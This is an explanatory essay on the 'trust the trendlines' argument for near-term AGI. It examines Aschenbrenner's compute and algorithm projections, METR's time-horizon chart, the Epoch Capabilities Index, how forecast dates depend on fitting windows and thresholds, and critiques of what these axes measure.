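# "Trust the trendlines": the appeal to straight lines on graphs in debates about imminent AGI

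## What "trust the trendlines" means and who says it

"Trust the trendlines" is a slogan in debates about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The slogan means that several measures of AI have grown at a steady rate for years, and that if they continue to do so, AGI will arrive soon, even if that feels implausible and nobody has a good theory of why the growth should continue. People with short timelines, who think AGI is likely or at least quite possible within a few years, often make this "trendline appeal", and one of them runs a leading AI company.

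The phrase comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and the company considered this leaking, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. On June 4, he released a book-length essay on where AI was heading, as Trent Kannegieter noted in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), and launched an AGI investment fund alongside it.

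In the introduction to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) describes a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, whom others had derided as crazy. He writes that they correctly predicted the advances of the past few years because they trusted the trendlines, but that whether they are also right about the next few years "remains to be seen".

He is bolder in the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. He writes that the people who saw progress coming "were scoffed at, but all they did was trust the trendlines". He then calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and says this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". More than a year had passed since OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, without a clear successor, and he was responding to commentators who said the whole approach had stalled.

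Aschenbrenner uses the phrase once more in the chapter, in a narrower sense. He says that individual improvements to training algorithms look random and every obstacle looks insurmountable, yet the long-run rate of improvement has been steady. He concludes, "Trust the trendline." This claim about the combined effect of many small discoveries is much easier to defend than a date for AGI.

It is hard to tell how strongly Aschenbrenner means the forecast, because his confidence varies within the chapter. Near the beginning, he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Toward the end, he writes, "We are on course for AGI by 2027." A few lines later, he says that the error bars are large, the supply of training data may run out, and the decade-long trends may break, and he finally asks people to take the possibility "extremely seriously". A defender can therefore fairly answer criticism of any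 one of these statements by pointing to another. He is more definite about what counts as AGI. He complains that people have been weakening the definition, and says he means a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs, including the work of an AI researcher. He allows that robotics might take longer.

Readers picked up the slogan immediately. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* listed it first among ten takeaways from the essay. It added that Aschenbrenner had a financial interest as an AI investor and that his view of AGI was a minority one in the industry.

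### Why the lines are straight

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. On an ordinary axis, such growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots upward. A logarithmic axis uses equal distances for equal multiples, so 1 to 10 takes up as much room as 10 to 100, and exponential growth appears as a straight line.

If a quantity starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after m months it equals h = h₀ × 2^(m/d). Taking logarithms gives log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + m/d, which is a line with slope 1/d, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every six months grows fourfold.

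Trusting a straight line of this sort to continue for one more doubling therefore means expecting an absolute gain larger than all the growth so far combined. On the graph, that gain looks the same size as each earlier doubling because it is the same in proportional terms.

The graph Aschenbrenner had in mind shows effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the calculation, that counts as a tenfold increase. He measures growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so a threefold increase is about half an OOM. Gains that multiply can be added when they are expressed in OOMs. A developer who uses ten times the hardware and an algorithm ten times as efficient gains one OOM from each, and the total of two OOMs is a hundredfold increase. Aschenbrenner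 expected roughly five OOMs in the four years after GPT-4.

This line tracks what goes into a model. He describes the resulting abilities by comparing models with children. He likens GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-schooler, so another jump of the same size should lead to roughly the level of an expert. He calls the comparison "highly imperfect". He also counts on progress from "unhobbling", which his graph leaves out. This means removing obvious handicaps, for instance by giving a model tools or letting it reason step by step before it answers. He considers it the hardest part to quantify.

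### Measuring ability: the time horizon and the Epoch index

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted a trendline to their capabilities. Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues, introduced the time horizon as a measure of what models can do. David Rein, a co-author, told Daniel Filan in the interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the project began because researchers needed a Y-axis. An ordinary benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, covers a narrow range of difficulty. Within a few years, models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it, and researchers have to build another, so nobody could plot GPT-2 and a 2025 model on the same scale.

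METR measures tasks by how long they take a competent human. Its staff collected tasks that take from a few seconds to eight or ten hours, nearly all in programming, cybersecurity, data analysis and machine learning. One of the shortest is to identify which of several files is likely to contain a password. A mid-length task might be to write twenty or thirty lines of code to process a small table of data, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the longest is to repair a neural network that someone has partly scrambled, which takes a machine learning engineer about eight hours. People with suitable expertise attempted many of the tasks, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow person would not dominate the result. The staff estimated the times for the other tasks.

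Then the models try. A given model usually succeeds at the short tasks and fails at the long ones, with a blurred zone between. For each model METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success as human task time increases:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8, and it is always shorter. The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fit a straight line through the leading models. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

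A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks like METR's that take a skilled person two hours. People often misread it as meaning that the AI works for two hours, or that it can do anything a person can do in two hours. The best models had a horizon of roughly two hours when Rein spoke to Filan in September 2025, and the horizon had doubled every seven months over the previous five or six years. Extending the trend backward, as Rein did in the interview, gives one hour in early 2025, half an hour in the spring of 2024 and a quarter of an hour around the middle of 2023.

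The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, deals with short-lived benchmarks by combining many of them. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate each AI model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. It estimates all these values together to best fit the recorded scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that share tests with each. Each model gets a single score on a scale whose zero and unit are set by convention.

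Plots of the ECI also show something close to a straight line in recent years, but on an ordinary axis, with the best score rising by a similar number of points each year. METR's line is straight only on a logarithmic axis. If METR's horizon were also plotted on an ordinary axis, someone might conclude from the ECI chart that AI is improving steadily and from METR's that it is exploding, even though both charts describe the same models.

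### How the METR chart became the best-known line

Beth Barnes, who heads METR, told a New York Times reporter that its staff had not foreseen "such a clear trend and such a straight line", in an article that The Indian Express republished. METR had about 30 employees in 2026, and by then its chart was well known beyond AI researchers. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic competed over their scores on it, and investors studied it for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or slowing down. The reporter wrote that it was perhaps only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart was holding up the global stock market.

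Part of the chart's appeal must be that it measures work in time. Everyone knows what an hour, a day or a month of work is, but few people outside the field can say what difference five orders of magnitude more effective compute, or ten more points on a capability index, would make. The chart also appears to lead somewhere familiar. If the line continues, the tasks grow to the size of projects and then of whole jobs.

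People who already trusted the trendline could also point to reports that it was getting steeper. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) gave METR's doubling time as about seven months, and perhaps as little as three for the newest models. In January 2026 METR published a revised version of its measurements with more long tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post responding to it, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling time of 3.6 months, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024. The New York Times article likewise gave a doubling time of three to four months.

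METR's staff are more careful with the chart than many people who cite it. Barnes told the Times reporter she was not sure how long the trend would continue. METR's researchers gave the reporter estimates from under 1% to around 10% for the chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, would begin that year. The chart also has serious critics, who mostly dispute what the tasks represent.

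### Three claims under one slogan

People who say "trust the trendlines" may mean that the trend has held so far, that it will hold for a while longer, or that AGI will therefore arrive by some date. Good past data can settle the first claim. The second also requires some reason to think that whatever drove the growth will persist. The third requires all of this and a way to say what point on the trendline corresponds to AGI, since none of the graphs measure AGI itself. People who accept the first claim often go on to accept the third without anyone arguing for the steps between.

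Rein's remarks to Filan are almost entirely about the past. He calls the exponential fit extremely robust over the period METR studied, but immediately adds that there are big questions about how far one can expect it to continue.

Others extend the line, but not as far as AGI. A METR staff member, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, guessed that by the end of 2026 AI agents would have a time horizon of over 100 hours on software tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it. This is a forecast of the measured quantity over a matter of months. The author also wonders whether the idea of a time horizon starts to break down once tasks take several weeks of work.

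Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, extends the same line much further, still on the condition that the trend continues. Starting from a 12-hour horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he projects that AI models will complete week-long tasks in 2028, month-long tasks a year later and year-long tasks in 2031. Those dates fit a seven-month doubling time if a week means all 168 of its hours. With a 40-hour working week, the same starting point and doubling time give week-long tasks in early 2027. So even a reader who fully accepts the trend needs to know its units before reading a date from it.

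Julian Schrittwieser's "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" is probably the purest statement of the appeal after Aschenbrenner's. Schrittwieser helped build the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero and was working at Anthropic when he published the post on September 27, 2025, according to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*. He too was arguing against talk of a slowdown. He compared the skeptics to politicians and journalists who treated Covid-19 as a remote possibility even after the exponential trend was clear. PPC Land reports that he projected models would work on their own through an eight-hour day by mid-2026, at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of that year, and models would often outperform experts by 2027. He drew on METR's chart and on GDPval, an OpenAI test of tasks from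 44 occupations. The projections have dates, so readers can check them. None of them depends on the term AGI, though a reader who accepts all three will likely think AGI is close.

The pandemic comparison caught on, and Read's *A.I.'s pandemic moment* found it to be the favorite image of the people most enthusiastic about AI. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) uses a related image, in which the sea draws back strangely far from the shore while most of the beachgoers carry on. In both, a few people read the early sign correctly and the crowd does not, a division also implied by Aschenbrenner's "scoffed at". This casts doubt on the skeptic's judgment before the skeptic has given a reason, which the data alone cannot do. Covid is also an example picked after the fact, from among the curves that kept rising long enough to matter.

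A forecast of AGI can use a trendline as evidence without assuming that the line will stay straight. *METR Time Horizons* expected the pace to fall back in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer raise their spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) so quickly. The post still takes the current rate to suggest a median of three years to AGI.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the appeal in several forms of quite different strength. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that "powerful AI" could be one to two years away or considerably further out, and he cited METR's figure of about four human hours of work for one of his company's models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted a bolder sentence from the same essay, in which Amodei wrote that if the exponential continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before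 AI surpasses people at practically every task. He called the continuation "not certain", but noted that the trend has a decade-long record. He therefore expresses doubt about whether the trend will last, but almost none about where it leads if it does.

The next month, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he expected human-level AI in one year and not in ten. "The end of the exponential" seems to mean the point where AI reaches that level, since Amodei did not describe progress as stopping. He began with what he called the weaker claim, a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. That claim hardly depends on the trend holding, since progress could slow a great deal and still get there in ten years. His remaining doubts concerned disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories,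 and tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery. He also brought up Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year for three years, and said that this growth obviously could not go on forever because the economy is only so large.

By June 2026 the condition had become shorter. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for only another year or two. He describes these laws as predicting an exponential increase in general cognitive ability as computing power increases. The published laws only relate computing power to a model's error in predicting text. Extending them to cognitive ability is an inference, though one supported by a lot of experience.

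Opinion about timelines swung during the same year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin recalls setting out to explain why people had again become bearish about AI and were pushing back their dates for AGI. He now thinks the result may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published. His new list of evidence includes AI "maybe" beginning to build itself, though he still gives four reasons why AGI could be a long way off. Aschenbrenner and Schrittwieser both wrote during lulls like the one Wiblin had tried to explain. At such times the slogan can serve as modest and fairly sensible advice not to revise a multi-year forecast because of a few quiet months.

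The forecasts differ in what they predict as much as in how confident they are. Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 is a system that can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Amodei's "powerful AI" is a higher bar. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make his descriptions precise and inferred that such a system would have to fully or almost fully automate both AI research and the scientific research and development that people in most companies could do remotely. A model could meet Aschenbrenner's standard for engineers and still fall well short of that.

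## Turning the slogan into an argument with stated premises

The trendline appeal is easier to judge when it is written as an argument with numbered steps:

1. Some measured quantity has grown at a steady rate.
2. It will go on growing at that rate at least until date D.
3. By date D it will have passed a threshold T.
4. An AI system past T is AGI, or can build AGI soon afterward.

If all four statements are true, AGI arrives at D or soon after. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to doubt at least one of the four.

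The graph is direct evidence only for the steady growth so far. The date D follows by arithmetic from a chosen starting value, growth rate and threshold, but more points on the graph cannot show that a system past the threshold is AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this complaint soon after METR published its chart in 2025. Many readers had taken the chart to confirm that AGI would come within five years. The post argued that the chart showed little about AGI and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

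Doubts about separate steps also compound. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that the growth continues until D, and a 70% chance that, if it does, a system past the threshold will be AGI. The argument then supports only a 56% chance of AGI by D. This is a minimum, because AGI could also arrive by a route that the graph does not track. For the same reason, refuting one step removes a reason to expect AGI by D but does not show that it will come later.

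The word "steady" also needs qualifying. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found that several had clearly sped up around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The faster growth favors short timelines, but it also means that a forecaster has to decide which past growth rate to extend.

By November 2026 some forecasters were relying on the speed-up itself. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and published their report on November 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's index of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research, with a lot of uncertainty. It also warned that growth from 2023 to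 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the change look bigger than it is. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". This argument goes beyond extending a straight line because it assumes that AI will keep speeding up its own development. METR's evidence for that assumption covers about a year at one company.

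### Aschenbrenner's count of OOMs

Aschenbrenner begins his count with computing power. The amount used to train leading models had grown by about half an OOM a year for a decade and a half. Drawing on Epoch AI's estimates, he says that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. He considers another two OOMs very likely by the end of 2027, and three plausible. He bases this forecast on the past trend, the investments companies were making, and partly on San Francisco rumor.

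Aschenbrenner puts progress in algorithms at about half an order of magnitude a year too. The best data come from ImageNet, a large set of labeled pictures that researchers use to test image recognition. The computation needed to reach a given accuracy on it fell at about that rate from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. For the newest models he had to work from indirect signs, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their efficiency gains. One sign was that GPT-4 cost about as much to use at its release as GPT-3 had at its own, although it was a far better model.

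His whole count looks like this:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | Basis of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs | Past trend, investment plans, rumor |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 | Past trend, partly inferred |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 | Sum of the two rows above |
| Unhobbling | Raw model to chatbot | Chatbot to agent | Judgment |
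| Ability | Preschooler to smart high-schooler | Smart high-schooler to expert | Analogy |

Two trends of half an OOM a year add up to four OOMs in four years, one fewer than the best guess of five. Part of the difference arises because the period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 is almost five years. Over exactly four years, reaching five OOMs would require the larger growth in computing power that he calls only plausible. The low end of his range, three OOMs, is also well below the 4.5 to 6 that separate GPT-2 from GPT-4, so even on his own figures, a second jump of that size might not be complete by 2027.

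His case for continued growth rests on causes as well as the past trend. AI companies were putting more money and talent into finding better algorithms, which should help offset the growing difficulty of finding them. The most serious obstacle he discusses is a shortage of text to train on. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, holds only about 30 trillion without duplicates. He thought companies would probably find a way around the shortage, mainly because deep learning had overcome every supposed limit before. That is a reasonable guess, but it depends on research that nobody had yet published.

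Aschenbrenner has measurements of unhobbling, the removal of a model's obvious handicaps, only for particular cases. In one experiment, people rated a small model trained on human feedback as highly as a model more than 100 times larger without such training. On a set of METR's agent tasks, GPT-4's success rate rose from 5% for the raw model to 20% with the further training it had at release, and to nearly 40% with better training, tools and supporting software. Human ratings and task success rates have no common unit, so he cannot add these gains to the five OOMs.

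His forecast still depends on them. He expects models to use a computer as a person does, to pick up the background that a new employee learns in the first month, and to keep working on one problem for weeks. He estimates that GPT-4 could usefully think for hundreds of tokens, about a few minutes of human thought, and that months of human thought would take millions. He then cites research on the board game Hex, in which extra thinking partly substitutes for extra training. If something similar held for language models, four OOMs more thinking might be worth three OOMs more training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He was right to expect progress here, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model later in 2024, but a result from a board game is weak evidence for the size of the gain.

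The remaining step goes from OOMs to abilities. More effective compute does improve models on measured tasks. Aschenbrenner cites OpenAI's finding that performance on coding problems improved consistently over six OOMs of computing power. But nobody has measured "another jump like GPT-2 to GPT-4". He treats equal numbers of OOMs as equal steps in ability, and equal steps in ability as equal periods of human development. He remarks that AI is developing at about three times the speed of a child. Going from age 4 to 17 in four years is about three times the normal speed, and four more years at that speed would lead to age 30. But counting OOMs doesn't explain why about five of them should correspond to 13 years of human development, or why the next five should correspond to another 13.

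He needs the count to end with a model that can do an AI researcher's job. In his next chapter, he argues that vast numbers of such systems could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. He can point to the growth in computing power, and the growth in algorithmic efficiency is a fair estimate, but he goes beyond the graph when he judges that this growth will produce an expert-level model and an automated researcher.

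### From 12 hours to a month

METR's line is easier to work with because it tracks tasks that models complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose that T is a task that takes a skilled person a month. With 2,000 working hours in a year, a month is 167 hours, and the number of doublings still to go is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

For a one-year task the same calculation gives log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait in days.

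METR (2026) fitted three doubling times to its revised measurements in January, each starting from a different year. Counting from early February 2026, they lead to these dates:

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | One-month task | One-year task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

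All three rows assume steady exponential growth from the same starting point. They differ only in where the forecaster begins to fit the line. That choice shifts the forecast date for one-month tasks by 13 months and for one-year tasks by 26. The gap is larger for longer tasks because an error in the doubling time accumulates with each doubling. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, assumed a doubling every six or seven months and so did not expect month-long tasks until 2028.

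Neither fit is clearly better. The one since 2019 uses the longest record, but that record includes GPT-2, which could do only tasks that take a person about two seconds. The fit since 2024 better reflects how companies build models now, but it is based on fewer models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. It also depends on the choice of tasks, since the doubling time was 109 days with METR's older set of tasks and 89 days with the newer one.

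Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. This easy stretch does not explain the fast recent rate, because models crossed it more slowly than the harder stretch that followed. By Lee's figures, the leading horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then reached 12 hours in the next 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months.

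The January fits also predate March 3, 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its statistical method, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The fix appears to have lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, or by roughly a quarter of a doubling. If the estimates for other recent models fell by similar amounts, new fits would be slightly less steep and the dates in the table slightly later.

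Newer measurements have not made the starting point much clearer. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks don't give reliable values above 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours instead of 12 would save only 0.4 of a doubling. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential growth continued for some capabilities, while models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. It gives four months as the doubling time in the original chart. At that rate, a 12-hour starting point in February 2026 leads to month-long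 tasks in May 2027 and year-long tasks in July 2028, close to the middle row of the table.

The figure of 12 hours is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of about 3.7 doublings (log₂(66 / 5)). That many doublings take 11 months at the fastest of the three rates and two years at the slowest. At the fastest rate, month-long tasks would have arrived in June 2026 if the true horizon were 66 hours, and would arrive in May 2027 if it were 5 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might change an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

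METR's task times are another source of error. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or between three and a half and eight months. Such an error moves every forecast date by the same amount, so it matters most for predicting a threshold only a few doublings away. It hardly affects the slope, but the doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

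### Choosing the threshold

METR's data don't establish a task length of a month or a year as the threshold for AGI. Choosing a year instead of a month requires 3.6 more doublings, which moves the forecast date back by 11 to 23 months, depending on the fit. METR counts a task as one coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task. Many jobs may consist largely of few-hour pieces that a manager could hand to different people, and a one-month threshold would be too high for those jobs. It might be too low for a research project in which each result determines what to try next.

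The forecaster also chooses a success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls the 50% level arbitrary and says it leaves out reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of about 4 hours at 80%, a quarter of the 16 hours at 50%. A forecaster who insists on 80% must therefore wait two more doublings, or between 6 and 13 months. METR finds very similar trends at the two levels, so the stricter standard lowers the line without making it much less steep.

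Allowing for the difference between test tasks and real work could add a longer delay. Naam calculated that horizons extrapolated from test scores were 33 times as long as the research tasks that AI completed with 80% success at OpenAI. Taken at face value, a factor of 33 adds five doublings, which would take 15 months at the fastest rate and 2.7 years at the slowest.

If T is an AI researcher's whole job, a single number of hours may be the wrong way to express it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that the company's agents completed 35% of internal research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. But the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A system could do well on average at very long tasks and still leave some necessary work to people, which would limit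 the speed of the research.

Advocates of short timelines reasonably reply that AI can help build AGI long before it can do the whole job. METR's findings at Anthropic support this, since researchers there mostly used AI as an assistant and progress still seems to have sped up. This makes the argument depend less on a sharp threshold, but forecasters then have to know how much partial help speeds up progress. Infobae reported that, in informal polls, some Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence and noted that one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company, whose progress had roughly doubled in speed.

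Forecast dates vary even more because people define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but 69 years is still a large gap between two milestones that sound so similar. The same ambiguity affects forecasts of a few years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi separates AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every digital task. He adds that small changes in how fast growth accelerates can shift the date dramatically.

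Using METR's line alone, a forecaster who fits the models since 2024 and sets the threshold at one-month tasks gets January 2027. Another who fits the models since 2019 and sets it at one-year tasks gets January 2030. Both start from the same 12 hours and assume steady growth, so the three-year difference comes entirely from the fitting window and the threshold.

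## Checking what the vertical axis measures

The forecasters who arrive at January 2027 and January 2030 choose different slopes and thresholds, but both assume that an hour on METR's chart is a sound unit of progress toward AGI. People who speak of "exponential progress" in AI make the stronger assumption that capability can be measured on a scale where equal steps mean equal amounts of capability, and nobody has such a scale.

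Test scores are better at showing which model is ahead than how far ahead it is. Suppose three models get 40%, 60% and 80% of the questions right on a math test. The ranking is probably correct, but the two gaps in mathematical ability may not be equal, because the questions that separate the top two models may be far harder than those that separate the bottom two. Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another would keep the ranking but could turn a straight line into a curve that rises more and more steeply.

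Seismologists have a similar choice of axis. One step of magnitude corresponds to about 32 times as much energy, so earthquakes of magnitude 5, 6 and 7 form a straight line when plotted by magnitude and a steep curve when plotted by energy. Seismologists can use both charts because energy is a physical quantity and they know how magnitude relates to it. AI researchers also have two charts, but they don't know what the equivalent of energy is for AI.

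The ECI chart is a nearly straight line, while METR's chart of time horizons curves steeply upward. By Naam's rule of thumb in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that recent progress has been 14 points a year. At that rate, the time horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which is about the rate on METR's own chart. Gaining 14 points a year is therefore roughly the same progress as a sevenfold yearly increase in task length, measured in different units. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before fitting trends to them, because this makes progress look approximately linear.

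An hour has a fixed size and a true zero, so the time horizon really does double, but it is much less clear that ability doubles with it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of about 12. If ability were proportional to hours, the gain of about 7 hours from that single update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI, and hardly anyone who used both models would say it was.

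A model's horizon could also grow exponentially while the model improves at a steady rate. Suppose each level of complexity combines four tasks from the level below, so four 15-minute tasks make a one-hour task, four of those make a four-hour task, and four of those make a 16-hour task. A model that climbs one level every eight months is improving at a steady rate, but its horizon quadruples with each level and so doubles every four months.

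Employers pay for work by the hour, which is some reason to use hours as the unit. But doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double a programmer's output. The programmer has to step in about half as often, but has more unfamiliar code to read each time before finding the mistake.

The lack of a scale for ability affects forecast dates less than claims about amounts of ability. If the threshold is a month-long task, a forecaster can extend METR's line to 167 hours and read off the date. Redrawing the chart on another axis moves the line and the threshold together, so the date stays the same. But Aschenbrenner's argument requires equal numbers of OOMs to produce equal jumps in ability, which no graph can show without a scale for ability. Claims that progress has sped up have the same problem. If a one-point gain near the top of an index represents less ability than a one-point gain lower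 down, the index can rise faster while ability grows at the same rate.

### Where the points on the Epoch index come from

The ECI might seem to escape this problem, since Epoch AI estimates ability from many benchmarks at once. For a model m and a benchmark b, the formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes difficulty. When capability and difficulty are equal, the expected score is 50%.

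The function σ determines how much capability each gain in score is worth. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, one two units above scores 88%, and one three units above scores 95%. Going from 50% to 73% therefore counts as the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. This equivalence follows from the choice of the logistic curve, and no one has measured it. With the cumulative normal curve, another S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for the same purpose, the step from 50% to 73% would be about a quarter larger than the step from 88% to 95%. Both curves might fit the scores about equally well.

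METR's formula has the same form, with the logarithm of the model's horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the human time in place of D. The important difference is that METR gets D from how long people took instead of estimating it from the models' scores, so the scale is tied to something outside the models.

The ECI also depends on which benchmarks researchers write. They design new tests to distinguish between current models, which since 2024 have been reasoning models. If newer tests favor what these models do best, the index could accelerate even if their other abilities were improving no faster than before.

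Epoch AI found some support for this worry when it checked four measures for a speed-up. The three that had sped up, including the ECI and METR's horizon, rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. The fourth, based on WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a speed-up.

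### METR's tasks and the people who timed them

METR's link to human working time depends on the quality of its tasks and on the people who did them. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes both and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

Witkin's case against the tasks begins with METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A computer can score every one of them. None requires working with or against other agents, few involve scarce resources, and few punish a single mistake. The environment usually stays the same unless the model changes it. METR turned these differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored its longer tasks on them. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks this should have been METR's main result.

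The 30% comes from METR's original study in early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how good current models are. The trend matters more for the forecasts. METR found that models did worse on the messier half of its tasks but did not improve on them at an obviously slower rate. But a computer scored those tasks too. Lee points out that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change, and people may disagree afterward about whether the job went well. Results on METR's tasks can't show how fast models are improving at that kind of work.

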